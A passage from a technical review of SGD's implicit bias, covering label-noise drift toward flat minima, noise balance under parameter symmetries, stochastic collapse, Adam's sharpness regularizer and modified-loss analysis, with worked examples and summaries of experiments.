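Now suppose that C = cH, with the same constant c everywhere on the manifold. Fresh label noise of variance σ² guarantees this, with c = σ²/B. The Lyapunov equation HΣ + ΣH = ηC then gives Σ = (ηc/2)P, where P projects onto the directions across the manifold. The directions along the manifold stay flat from point to point and add nothing to the change in Tr H, so Tr(P ∂ₜH) = ∂ₜ Tr H. The average force is therefore

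−(ηc/4) ∂ₜ Tr H

Each SGD step multiplies the force by η, so the weights drift towards flatter points by about η²c/4 times the slope of Tr H per step.

The two-weight network with output w₁w₂x has minima along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, where the Hessian has trace w₁² + w₂². With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and a batch of one, a displacement off the hyperbola decays within about 6 steps for a run that starts at (4, ¼). The drift along the hyperbola is far slower. According to the formula, w₁² − w₂² shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 every 1/(η²σ²) = 10,000 steps. The weights reach (2, ½) after about 14,500 steps and (1.03, 0.97) after 50,000. They stay near the hyperbola throughout and end near its flattest point.

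The drift requires noise across the manifold and curvature that changes along it. In linear regression the Hessian is the same everywhere, so there is no drift. The noise of plain SGD vanishes at an exact fit, so it stops at the first one it reaches. Most of the theorems therefore assume label noise. The derivation also requires the fluctuations across the manifold to settle long before the weights have drifted far, which holds if the smallest positive curvature is much larger than η.

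### From a local result to a global one

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves an early version of the result. It assumes squared error, a smooth model and bounded label noise of constant variance, with SGD starting within about √η of a point with zero training error. The regularizer is the average of ‖∇f‖² over the examples, where f is the network's output. On the manifold, this equals Tr H for the loss ½(f − y)². If the regularizer has a non-zero slope along the manifold, then after η^(−1.6) steps the weights have moved a distance of order η^0.4 and the regularizer has fallen by a similar amount. If the slope is zero, the weights stay within η^0.44 of the starting point. Ignoring constants, η = 0.001 gives 63,000 steps and a distance of 0.06. The distance goes to zero with η, so the theorem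 covers only the beginning of the drift.

Every point on the hyperbola corresponds to the same function, but in other models the drift changes the predictions. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Here the regularizer is proportional to the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favors low rank. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. With label noise the test error also fell to zero, though much more slowly, whereas without it the test error levelled off at a high value. In another test, small networks fitted 12 data points with one-dimensional inputs. The networks trained with label noise settled on simple piecewise linear curves, while the curves fitted without it varied with the initialization.

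Blanc and colleagues also point out that SGD with label noise of ±ε is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with targets y + ε and y − ε. A similar drift may therefore occur without added noise whenever no model can fit the data exactly, but they leave this as an open problem.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the weights over a much longer distance by repeating the local argument around a sequence of reference points. They also kept the learning rate finite. The exact variance of the jitter along an eigenvector with curvature h is (ησ²/B)/(2 − ηh), and substituting it for the SDE's value gives a drift down the slope of

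L + (ησ²/B) R, where R = −(1/(2η)) Tr log(I − ηH/2)

For small η, R is ¼Tr H, as derived above. At larger η, it penalizes large eigenvalues more heavily. A small increase in an eigenvalue h adds twice as much to R at ηh = 1 as it does in the small-η limit, and 20 times as much at ηh = 1.9. As the sharpest direction approaches the stability limit, its eigenvalue dominates R. The ratio η/B does not capture this effect, so a large learning rate flattens minima more than the linear scaling rule implies.

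The theorem requires the network's outputs and their first two derivatives to change at a bounded rate, and η to stay below the stability limit by a fixed margin. The loss must not be too flat near its minima, and the run must start close to a point with almost zero loss. Under these conditions, SGD with label noise comes close to an approximately stationary point of the regularized loss within a number of steps polynomial in 1/η. "Stationary" is defined strictly enough that an arbitrary minimum of L does not qualify. The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because SGD may not stay near the stationary point, and that point need not be the flattest minimum.

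Heavy-ball momentum multiplies the coefficient of R by 1/(1 − β). It also makes the weights move 1/(1 − β) times as fast under any steady force, so at β = 0.9 the drift per step is about 100 times as large as without momentum.

Damian and colleagues tested their account by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy, and the other came from first training on random labels and had 48%. They then trained from each with a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from the full-batch solution and came within 1% of it from the other. Tr H fell as accuracy rose, and larger learning rates had a stronger effect.

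However, some of the improvement in this experiment could come from a change in the loss rather than from the drift. Flipping labels changes the cross-entropy loss so that full confidence in the training label is no longer the best prediction. In the two-class version of the theory, flipping labels with probability p makes C exactly equal to H/B, because the best model assigns probability p to the wrong label, as the Fisher argument requires.

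### The limiting equation on the manifold

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, found the complete limit as η goes to zero, for noise of any covariance. Their method tracks Φ(θ), the point on the manifold that gradient flow would reach from θ. A small step down the gradient leaves Φ unchanged, because it stays on the same flow line. Only the noise moves Φ, partly by pushing it directly along the manifold and partly through the curvature of Φ. If one unit of time stands for 1/η² steps, this motion has a finite speed as η shrinks. Li, Wang and Arora adapted a theorem that Katzenberger proved in 1991 and obtained an SDE that stays on the manifold:

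dθ = (PₜCPₜ)^½ dW − ½ Pₜ∇Tr(SH) dt + two further drift terms

Here Pₜ projects onto the directions along the manifold, and S is the jitter covariance divided by η. S solves HS + SH = C⊥, where C⊥ is the noise covariance across the manifold. The gradient acts only on H, with S held constant. One of the further terms keeps θ on the curved manifold, and the other appears if the noise along the manifold is correlated with the noise across it.

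The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives and that its local minima form a smooth manifold on which H has constant rank. It also assumes that gradient flow from any point in some neighborhood of the manifold converges to the manifold, and that the solution of the SDE stays in that neighborhood. Then, as η → 0, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the SDE's position at time T. At η = 0.001 and T = 1, this is a million steps, whereas the ordinary SDE theorems cover a thousand.

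With C = cH there is no noise along the manifold, and the equation reduces to a deterministic flow down the slope of (c/4)Tr H. This is the same drift as before, now valid over the whole path. With isotropic noise, C = cI, the weights instead perform Brownian motion on the manifold with an added drift of

−(c/4) ∇ log|H|₊

where |H|₊ is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. Li, Wang and Arora print ½ in place of ¼, but their general formula gives ¼. This value also agrees with the Gibbs distribution, which favors a minimum in proportion to 1/√|H|₊.

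For other kinds of noise, the drift need not be the gradient of any function. At each point it reduces Tr(SH) with S held fixed, but S changes as the weights move, so the drift can push the weights all the way around a loop. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) summarizes the theory as showing that SGD, once on a manifold of minima, continues to minimize the trace of the Hessian. This holds when the noise covariance is proportional to H, a condition the paper states explicitly, but not for minibatch noise in general.

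### Sparse regression and the shape of the noise

The drift has a provable benefit in a diagonal linear network, a simple model that is linear in its d inputs but nonlinear in its weights. The model writes each coefficient as uⱼ² − vⱼ², so it has 2d weights. If the inputs are +1 or −1, then Tr H on the manifold is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For given coefficients, the smallest possible trace is four times the sum of their absolute values. Label noise therefore leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients at zero.

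For example, suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the training inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), all with target 1. Every exact fit has the form (1 + a, −a, −a, a). The sum of the coefficients' absolute values is smallest at a = 0, which gives the true coefficients. The sum of their squares is smallest at a = −¼, which gives (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼).

Gradient descent finds the second solution if the initial weights are very large and equal. The weights then hardly change relative to their size, so the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. This is called the kernel regime. Li, Wang and Arora prove that with Gaussian inputs and N examples, the expected error in this regime is at least a fraction 1 − N/d of the untrained model's error, for any learning-rate schedule. Gradient descent in this regime therefore needs a number of examples proportional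 to d. SGD with label noise needs only about r log d examples if r coefficients are non-zero, and it succeeds from almost any initialization. For d = 10,000 and r = 50, that is about 460 examples, with which kernel training would still have at least 95% of its initial error. The theorem guarantees that SGD with label noise succeeds for a small enough learning rate η and a suitable multiple of 1/η² steps, but it does not specify how small η must be or what the multiple is.

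HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already proved a similar result in *Shape Matters* for a version that uses only vⱼ², with true coefficients of 0 or 1. Their proof requires about r² examples and a learning rate that falls in three phases. In the first phase, the label noise is strong enough to overwhelm the gradient, so the small-noise analysis above does not apply.

HaoChen and colleagues explain the effect with a random walk in which each step multiplies v by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. The mean of v never changes, but a typical v shrinks, because a rise followed by a fall multiplies v by 1 − η². With η = 0.1, a walk that starts at 1 typically falls to about 0.007 after 1,000 steps. Constant steps of 0.1 would instead spread the walk over a range of about ±3. The walk stays near zero because the noise is weakest there. For small steps, the walk shrinks v at the same rate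 as the drift down the slope of Tr H in their model, so the two explanations describe the same effect.

Isotropic noise does not concentrate the parameters near the flattest minimum. On the hyperbola, the long-run density per unit of length is proportional to 1/√(w₁² + w₂²), which is highest at the flat point (1, 1). But the length of the curve per unit of log w₁ is proportional to √(w₁² + w₂²), so the two factors cancel. Intervals of equal length in log w₁ therefore have equal probability, and since log w₁ is unbounded, there is no stationary distribution. HaoChen and colleagues prove a similar result for their model. When all the true coefficients are zero and N is at most d/3, the Gibbs distribution has infinite total weight at every temperature, with probability at least 0.9 over the data. Zero is the flattest solution, but slightly sharper solutions occupy a far larger volume and have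 more total weight.

They also compared the kinds of noise when training a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise at its best strength improved it by about 2. This supports the claim that noise strength alone does not determine the outcome, although VGG-19 does not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

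*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) tested label noise on a problem with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 non-zero coefficients, adding the noise only during the first 1,000 steps. The noise led to a better solution but slowed the fall in training loss, and according to the paper, too much noise can prevent convergence.

### Mixing in networks with normalization

The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora does not apply to networks with normalization layers and weight decay. Shrinking the weights of such a network leaves its output unchanged but reduces the weight-decay penalty, so the regularized loss has no minimum. Li, Wang and Yu solved this in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (2022) by tracking the direction of the weight vector and rescaling time according to its length.

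In a normalized network, the length of the weight vector θ determines how fast its direction drifts. Gradients are inversely proportional to ‖θ‖, so a step with learning rate η changes the direction as if the learning rate were η/‖θ‖². If the noise has total variance s² at length 1, noise and weight decay λ balance in the long run at ‖θ‖⁴ = ηs²/(2λ), which makes the learning rate for the direction √(2ηλ)/s. The drift takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the inverse square of this rate, or on the order of 1/(ηλ). Without weight decay, the weight vector keeps growing and its direction changes more and more slowly, so reaching the same point takes exponentially longer.

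Li, Wang and Yu prove that the distribution of the direction converges to the same equilibrium wherever training starts near the manifold. This partly proves the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture, which Li, Lyu and Arora proposed in 2020. The proof assumes that the minima of unit length form a compact, connected, analytic manifold, that ηλ goes to zero, and that η is at most a constant multiple of λ. It also assumes that the noise acts in every direction along the manifold.

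The last condition excludes the label-noise case, in which all the noise is across the manifold and a run can stop at whichever stationary point of Tr H it reaches first. It also excludes ordinary minibatch noise at zero loss. Even when the loss is positive, minibatch noise has too low a rank to meet the condition if there are many more flat directions than examples. The result on convergence from every starting point therefore applies to models with persistent noise and relatively few flat directions.

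In a ten-dimensional normalized model whose minima form a circle, 60 runs per setting spread around the circle at about the predicted rate for learning rates from 0.01 to 0.0001. Li, Wang and Yu also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005, for which 1/(ηλ) is 2,500 steps. Training accuracy, test accuracy and the weight norm all leveled off within 100 epochs. At different times, they dropped the learning rate to 0.001 and trained for another 1,000 epochs to find the corresponding point on the manifold. The later they dropped it, the higher the final test accuracy, up to a point well beyond epoch 100. This is good evidence that the weights keep moving in a useful direction while the loss looks settled, but it does not establish the equilibrium, and η was 1,600 times λ.

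### Adam and local SGD

Near the manifold with label noise, the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale each weight's step is about Cᵢᵢ = cHᵢᵢ. If D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√(cHᵢᵢ), the jitter has covariance (ηc/2)D instead of (ηc/2)P. Substituting it into −½Tr(Σ ∂ₜH) gives a force of

−(η√c/2) ∂ₜ Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ

so Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of their sum. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, derived this regularizer rigorously, together with an SDE on the manifold that covers Adam, RMSprop and several related optimizers.

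In a diagonal linear network, Adam's regularizer is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the coefficients' absolute values, which favors sparse solutions even more strongly than the sum of absolute values does. In the four-input example, the sum of square roots is 1 at the true solution and 2.4 at (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼), while the sums of absolute values are 1 and 1.5. With 10,000 inputs and 50 non-zero coefficients, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the number of examples grew.

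The regularizer may not fully explain this difference. Li, Wen and Lyu also tested variants that replace Adam's square root with another power, as low as 0.01. Variants with small powers produced the same abrupt recovery, although their regularizer is almost the same as SGD's.

Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix with linear networks of 2 and 5 layers. It reached a smaller sum of square roots but a larger Tr H and a higher test error. In this problem, a small Tr H corresponds to a low-rank solution. Adam's regularizer depends on the curvatures of individual weights and has no such link to rank.

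The proof for adaptive optimizers assumes a compact manifold, bounded gradients and no weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, which applies weight decay as a separate step. It also assumes that 1 − β₂, the rate at which the average of squared gradients changes, is of order η². The matrix experiments used η = 0.001 and the common setting β₂ = 0.999, which make 1 − β₂ a thousand times larger than η², so the predicted regularizer seems to hold somewhat beyond the proven range. The error bound is of order η^¼, which is still 0.18 at that learning rate.

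In local SGD, several machines train separately for a number of steps and then average their weights. *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) finds that this strengthens the drift when the learning rate is small and training is long enough. The drift formula suggests that this happens because each machine has noisier gradients. When K machines split a batch, each one's noise covariance is K times that of the whole batch. With enough steps between averages, each machine's jitter, and so its drift, can grow up to K times as large. Averaging cancels much of the jitter but leaves the drift, because every machine drifts in the same direction.

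## Parameter symmetries, balance between layers and exact results for linear networks

The drift along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 also follows from a symmetry of the network. Multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each continuous symmetry of this kind, but finite noisy steps change that quantity. In simple linear networks, this makes it possible to calculate stationary distributions far from any minimum.

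### A conserved quantity and its decay

Let u and v be the two weights and w = uv their product. The loss on a minibatch depends on the weights only through w. If g is the derivative of that loss with respect to w, the gradients are gv for u and gu for v. Under gradient flow, u² and v² change at the same rate, −2gw, so u² − v² stays constant. An SGD step replaces u with u − ηgv and v with v − ηgu. Squaring both and subtracting gives

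u² − v² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues prove in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (2026) that this identity is exact. Every step with η|g| below √2 shrinks the imbalance, and if the gradients keep fluctuating, the weights approach u² = v².

Fresh label noise of variance σ² keeps the average of g² at about σ² on the hyperbola. The imbalance then falls by a factor of e every 1/(η²σ²) steps, the same rate as the drift towards flat points. Without label noise, the decay soon stops. Full-batch training from (2, 0) at η = 0.01 loses only about 0.1% of the imbalance before it fits the data near (2.06, 0.49).

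A step can increase the imbalance if g is very large. Aladrah and colleagues show that, with w held fixed, the average squared imbalance shrinks if η²⟨g⁴⟩ < 2⟨g²⟩. For Gaussian g with mean zero, this requires the standard deviation of ηg to be below about 0.82. They hold w fixed because a step changes w by an amount of order η, but the imbalance only by an amount of order η².

### Noise balance in larger networks

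Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the result to weight vectors u and v of any size. They require that multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by it leaves every example's loss unchanged. This holds, for example, for the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden rectified linear unit. In the SDE,

d(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/dt = η(Tr C_u − Tr C_v)

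where C_u and C_v are the noise covariances of the two gradients. The equation has no random term, because the symmetry makes each noise kick change ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² equally to first order. With discrete steps, the second-moment matrix M replaces C. For a batch of one, Ziyin and colleagues recover this correction by adding the modified-loss term to the SDE.

Multiplying u by k and v by 1/k divides Tr C_u by k² and multiplies Tr C_v by k². The two traces are therefore equal at only one positive value of k, where k⁴ = Tr C_u/Tr C_v, and the flow moves the weights towards it. Balanced noise does not imply equal norms. In a network with 20 inputs, 200 rectified linear units and 20 outputs, SGD balanced the noise of the two layers closely but their norms only approximately.

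Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cover a wider class of symmetries, in which a small transformation changes θ by a multiple of Aθ for some symmetric matrix A. Gradient flow conserves θᵀAθ, while in the SDE with weight decay λ,

d(θᵀAθ)/dt = η Tr(CA) − 2λθᵀAθ

For a network with normalization layers, A is the identity, and the equation gives the earlier balance between noise and weight decay. Without weight decay, such a network has no finite balance point. If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, as it does for rescaling, noise in one group of weights can balance noise in the other.

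The theorem guarantees a unique balance point among the weight settings that the symmetry connects, unless the noise vanishes, as it does when the model fits the data exactly. Ziyin and colleagues consider this exception irrelevant to large language models because the amount of available text far exceeds the size of the models.

For a two-layer linear network with output UWx at its best fit, the balance condition is

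WQₓWᵀ/Tr Qₓ = UᵀQ_εU/Tr Q_ε

where Qₓ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs and Q_ε is the covariance of the label noise. If both are multiples of the identity, a network with ten inputs and one output ends with ‖W‖² ten times as large as ‖U‖². Weight decay alone would make the two equal.

Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD reached sharper solutions for some data distributions and flatter ones for others, and concluded that SGD training has no causal relationship with sharpness. Their findings are compatible with the drift towards small Tr H. If the label noise is equally strong in every output and independent between outputs, C is proportional to H, and their balance condition is also the condition for the smallest Tr H among networks related by the symmetry. The two conditions differ if some outputs are noisier than others.

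They tested the prediction on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of tanh units, trained to reproduce its 40 inputs. The label noise on one output had five times the variance of the noise on the others. After 10,000 steps, the internal representations learned by SGD agreed well with the formula for linear networks, but those learned by full-batch training did not.

Deep linear networks have a balance point at which the layers between the first and last are multiples of orthogonal matrices with equal norms. Only the first and last layers then scale different directions by different amounts. In a linear network trained on MNIST, the norms of the middle layers converged to a common value, whether they started equal or unequal.

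Noise balance can also make training more stable. In a small matrix factorization problem with a common initialization scheme, SGD diverged at a learning rate of η = 0.008. When training began with 5,000 steps at η = 0.001, the noise reduced the sharpness, and SGD then remained stable at 0.008. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why practitioners start training with a low learning rate.

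### An exact stationary distribution

Ziyin, Li and Ueda also solved the SDE for the two-weight model with loss (wx − y)², without the usual factor ½. Let r = η/B, let β₂ be the average of xy, which they take to be positive, and let α₃ be the variance of xy. Once the weights are balanced, the stationary density for w > 0 is

p(w) ∝ w^(β₂/(2α₃r) − 3/2) · G(w)^(−1 − β₂/(4α₃r)) · E(w)

Here G(w) = α₁w² − 2α₂w + α₃ is a quarter of the variance of the single-example gradient with respect to w, where α₁ is the variance of x² and α₂ is the covariance of x² and xy. The factor E(w) stays between two positive constants.

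The density is integrable near w = 0 only if r < β₂/α₃. Above this critical ratio, all the probability collapses onto u = v = 0, and the network learns nothing. With balanced weights near zero, a discrete update on one example multiplies u by about 1 + 2ηxy. The average of xy makes u grow, but fluctuations in xy make a typical u shrink, as in the multiplicative random walk of HaoChen and colleagues. Above the critical ratio, the fluctuations are large enough for the shrinking to outweigh the growth. For a batch of one, the correction from C to M lowers the critical ratio to β₂/(α₃ + β₂²).

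Suppose x is a standard Gaussian and y = x + ε, where ε has variance 1, so the best value of w is 1. Then α₁ = α₂ = 2, α₃ = 3 and β₂ = 1, and the critical ratio in the SDE is ⅓. For small r, the density peaks at about 1 − 3r, so the noise biases w towards zero. The variance of w is about 0.02 at r = 0.01, 0.34 at r = 0.25 and 0.19 at r = 0.3, and it is zero for r ≥ ⅓. Ziyin and colleagues call this fall in the variance at high noise "fluctuation inversion".

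The model also has several kinds of memory:

- If both weights start at zero, they stay there. Any mixture of a point mass at zero and the density above is therefore stationary.
- Balanced weights never learn the wrong sign of w. If u = −v, then w is negative and shrinks to zero instead of crossing it.
- A wider model adds up several products uᵢvᵢ. Once balanced, they all change by the same factor at each step, so their ratios never change. With three or more layers, the products instead converge to a common size.

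Ziyin and colleagues also describe a loss of ergodicity, meaning that SGD is not equally likely to reach all solutions with the same training loss. This happens because noise balance favors one point among all the weight settings that the symmetry connects. In very deep models, the ratio of depth to width acts like extra noise, and a model that is too narrow for its depth collapses to zero.

For large w, the two-layer density falls like w^(−7/2) for any data and learning rate, so the average loss is always finite. With the same data, the one-layer model has infinite average loss when r ≥ ½. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that this explains why networks can train at learning rates close to the stability limit without a large loss. However, when r > ⅓, the two-layer model keeps its loss finite by always predicting zero. The result also depends on continuous time. With discrete steps, almost every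 step overshoots when w is large, so a run with Gaussian inputs can diverge even though the SDE cannot.

The stationary distribution also conflicts with the use of SGD as a Bayesian sampler. All its probability lies on the balanced set u² = v², which has zero area, while the posterior spreads over the whole plane, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite. Mandt and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming positive curvature in every direction, which rules out a rescaling symmetry.

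### Noise as a smaller initialization

A similar conserved quantity explains why SGD finds sparser solutions than gradient flow in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient is uⱼ² − vⱼ². Gradient flow conserves uⱼvⱼ, while SGD shrinks it. If the loss is a quarter of the squared residual, an SGD step on one example with residual e multiplies uⱼ by 1 − ηexⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + ηexⱼ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − η²e²xⱼ².

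When all weights start at α, gradient flow leads to the exact fit that minimizes a known function of the coefficients. For small α, this function is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which favors sparse solutions, and for large α it approaches the sum of their squares. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that SGD, modelled as an SDE, minimizes the same function with a smaller α for each coefficient:

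αⱼ → αⱼ exp(−2ηaⱼ ∫L dt)

Here aⱼ is the average of xⱼ², and the loss is integrated over the whole run. The noise is proportional to the loss, so when the loss falls more slowly, α shrinks more and the solution is sparser. The theorem holds with high probability for small enough learning rates. Its noise model matches the trace of the true noise covariance only to leading order in the number of examples.

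On the same sparse regression problem as in the label-noise test, SGD had a lower validation error than gradient descent at each initialization scale α tested, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. In another test, SGD started from α = 0.01 and gradient descent from the smaller values that the formula gave for that SGD run. Both reached about the same solution, as the theorem predicts. SGD's advantage should vanish for very large α, because the loss then falls so fast that its integral over time is close to zero.

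### Label noise and the Lasso

Label noise keeps the weights moving after the network fits the data, so the products uⱼvⱼ continue to shrink. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analysed this case with a finite noise level, whereas the drift theorems described earlier take the limit η → 0. Their model has non-negative coefficients bⱼ = θⱼ². Full-batch gradient descent adds fresh errors of variance σ² to all N targets at each step, and the SDE for log bⱼ has the average drift

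−∂ⱼ[average squared residual + δ Σ aⱼbⱼ], with δ = ησ²/N

The expression in brackets is the objective of a weighted Lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty arises because multiplicative noise lowers the average logarithm of a weight.

The weights aⱼ make the result depend on the scale of the inputs. With a single example whose input is (1, 2), the ordinary Lasso would use only the second input, because a smaller coefficient on it fits the label. Label noise favors the first input, because its penalty per unit of coefficient is four times smaller.

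Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that when the noise level δ is below a threshold, the coefficients that are zero in the true solution go to zero exponentially fast, while the others keep fluctuating within a distance of order √δ of the Lasso solution. Above a higher threshold, all the coefficients go to zero. The theorem does not cover noise levels between the two thresholds. For nearly uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the lower threshold is about twice the smallest non-zero coefficient and the higher one about twice the largest. The theorem also assumes that the data determine a single sparse solution, which requires the relevant inputs not to be too strongly correlated with the others.

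Experiments testing the theory used 40 examples with 100 inputs and 4 non-zero coefficients, at η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.001. Training with label noise came within about √δ = 0.0016 of the sparse solution, while gradient descent and SGD without label noise did not reach it. Adding minibatch sampling to label noise made no visible difference.

### Stochastic collapse

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study the attraction towards zero in general networks. They call a set of weights invariant if SGD can never leave it. One example is the set where all of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, if the activation function is zero at zero. Another is the set where two units of the same layer have identical weights, since they then receive identical gradients. Each set corresponds to a smaller network within the larger one.

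In one dimension, let θ = 0 be invariant, and let c(θ) be the gradient noise variance, which must vanish there. Close to zero, the noise is proportional to θ, and a typical log|θ| changes at the rate −L″(0) − (η/4)c″(0). SGD's SDE is therefore attracted to zero if

L″(0) + (η/4)c″(0) > 0

The curvature L″(0) can be negative, so noise can hold the weights at a local maximum of the training loss. Chen and colleagues show this with the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² and a noise term ζθ dW. For small ζ, the stationary distribution has peaks near the minima at ±1. At ζ² = 2, it collapses onto zero, where the loss is ¼. In more than one dimension, they give a sufficient condition for collapse but not a necessary one, because some directions can attract while others repel.

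They looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, after replacing the rectified linear units with a smooth alternative. They grouped hidden units whose weight vectors differed by less than 10% of their length. Many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. The theory does not fully explain the measurements, because the effect of batch size was complicated, while the condition above depends on η and B only through η/B.

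Collapse can improve predictions by suppressing weak patterns that are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network trained on noisy outputs of a teacher network, with gradient noise of constant amplitude ζ. A pattern of strength s in the training data disappears from the trained network if s < ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate. When the learning rate is then reduced, some suppressed patterns can grow again, but those closer to zero take longer.

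This suggests why a long period at a high learning rate can help even when the loss has stopped falling. In the two image classifiers, training loss and test accuracy leveled off after about 10,000 steps at η = 0.1. Runs that kept this rate longer before dropping to 0.01 reached higher test accuracy and had fewer independent units, but the experiment does not establish that the collapse caused the improvement. Li, Wang and Yu also found that delaying the drop helped on CIFAR-10, which they explained by drift along a manifold of minima.

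### Learning one mode at a time

Gradient flow in a deep linear network that starts from small weights learns the singular values of the teacher matrix, the strengths of its separate input–output patterns, from largest to smallest. Corlouer and colleagues asked whether SGD noise changes this order. They assumed fresh data with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of unit variance, equal balance between the layers, and a network whose patterns stay aligned with the teacher's. Each mode then follows its own SDE. For two layers, a mode of current strength w and target strength s has the gradient drift 2(s − w)w and the diffusion

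(4η/B)(2(s − w)² + σ²)w²

where σ² is the label noise variance. The SDE also has a smaller drift caused by the noise.

Without noise, w follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from w = 0.001, a mode with s = 1 reaches half its final strength after 3.5 units of time, and one with s = ½ after 6.2. Without label noise, the diffusion is greatest at w = s/2 for two layers and at 0.6s for four. A peak in the noise therefore means the network is about to finish learning a mode.

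In their experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but more slowly, even though the layers were not fully balanced or aligned. But the SDE describes the timing poorly. In one comparison, discrete SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulated SDE took 30.

Without label noise, the stationary distribution of each mode is a point mass at w = s, where gradient flow also ends. With label noise, it is approximately a Boltzmann (Gibbs) distribution. For small η/B and two layers, this is close to a Gaussian with variance (η/B)σ²s. Histograms of the largest mode at the end of SGD training showed both shapes. Corlouer and colleagues place the center of the Gaussian slightly above s, which conflicts with the exact two-weight solution, whose mean is slightly below the best value. They also suspect that the distribution eventually shrinks to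 a point even with label noise.

These results apply when η/B is small. In the two-weight model with the usual factor ½ in the loss, the critical ratio of Ziyin and colleagues becomes 2s/(2s² + σ²). For weak modes, this is about 2s/σ², so the weakest modes collapse first as η/B rises. So noise can prevent the network from learning its weakest patterns even when it leaves the order of learning unchanged.

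### Designing a bias

Aladrah and colleagues reverse the problem by choosing how the predictor depends on the weights so that SGD prefers certain values. They use the real and imaginary parts of a differentiable function of the complex number u + iv. The gradients of the two parts are perpendicular, so gradient flow conserves the real part if the imaginary part is the predictor. For example, (u + iv)²/2 gives the predictor uv and the conserved quantity (u² − v²)/2.

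To favor the values −1 and +1, they chose

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

The gradient of w vanishes at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where w equals 1 and −1 respectively, so SGD cannot move the weights from these points, even with gradient noise. An SGD step multiplies u by 1 − 3ηvg. If the noise is strong enough, u shrinks to zero and v approaches 1 or −1, much as in stochastic collapse.

The second argument measures how much weight space corresponds to each value of w once the conserved quantity has reached zero. For the predictor uv, this volume is proportional to 1/|w|, which favors zero. The volume depends only on geometry and leaves out the strength of the noise at each point, so it is not a stationary distribution. The exact density for the two-weight model also contains factors that depend on η/B and the data.

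The test was to recover the interactions between 60 magnetic spins from measurements of their total energy. Each of the 1,770 interactions was either −1 or +1, and the 1,062 measurements were too few to determine them by ordinary linear regression. The designed model used a batch size of one and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Its summed error over all interactions averaged 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ over ten runs. A model with an explicit penalty for values other than ±1 reached 2 × 10⁻¹², and ordinary regression reached 893, or about 0.5 per interaction.

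The comparison shows that a parametrization can replace a penalty when the form of the answer is known in advance. But Aladrah and colleagues chose the settings of all three models by comparing the results with the true interactions, which would be unknown in a real application. All ten runs also used the same interactions, measurements and starting weights, so they test only the effect of training noise.

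## Modified-loss analysis of finite step size

A finite step changes the path of training even without noise. Gradient flow adjusts its direction continuously, while gradient descent computes the gradient once per step and moves in a straight line. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, expresses this difference as a correction to the loss. The corrected loss describes the path of a run, which the effective potential does not.

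### One step of gradient descent

Gradient flow obeys θ′ = −∇L. Differentiating again gives θ″ = H∇L, so in a time η the flow moves the weights from θ₀ to

θ₀ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + terms of order η³

Gradient descent goes to θ₀ − η∇L and so misses the flow by about (η²/2)H∇L. Backward error analysis looks for a different flow, θ′ = −∇L + ηf, that passes closer to the point gradient descent reaches. In a time η, this flow moves the weights to

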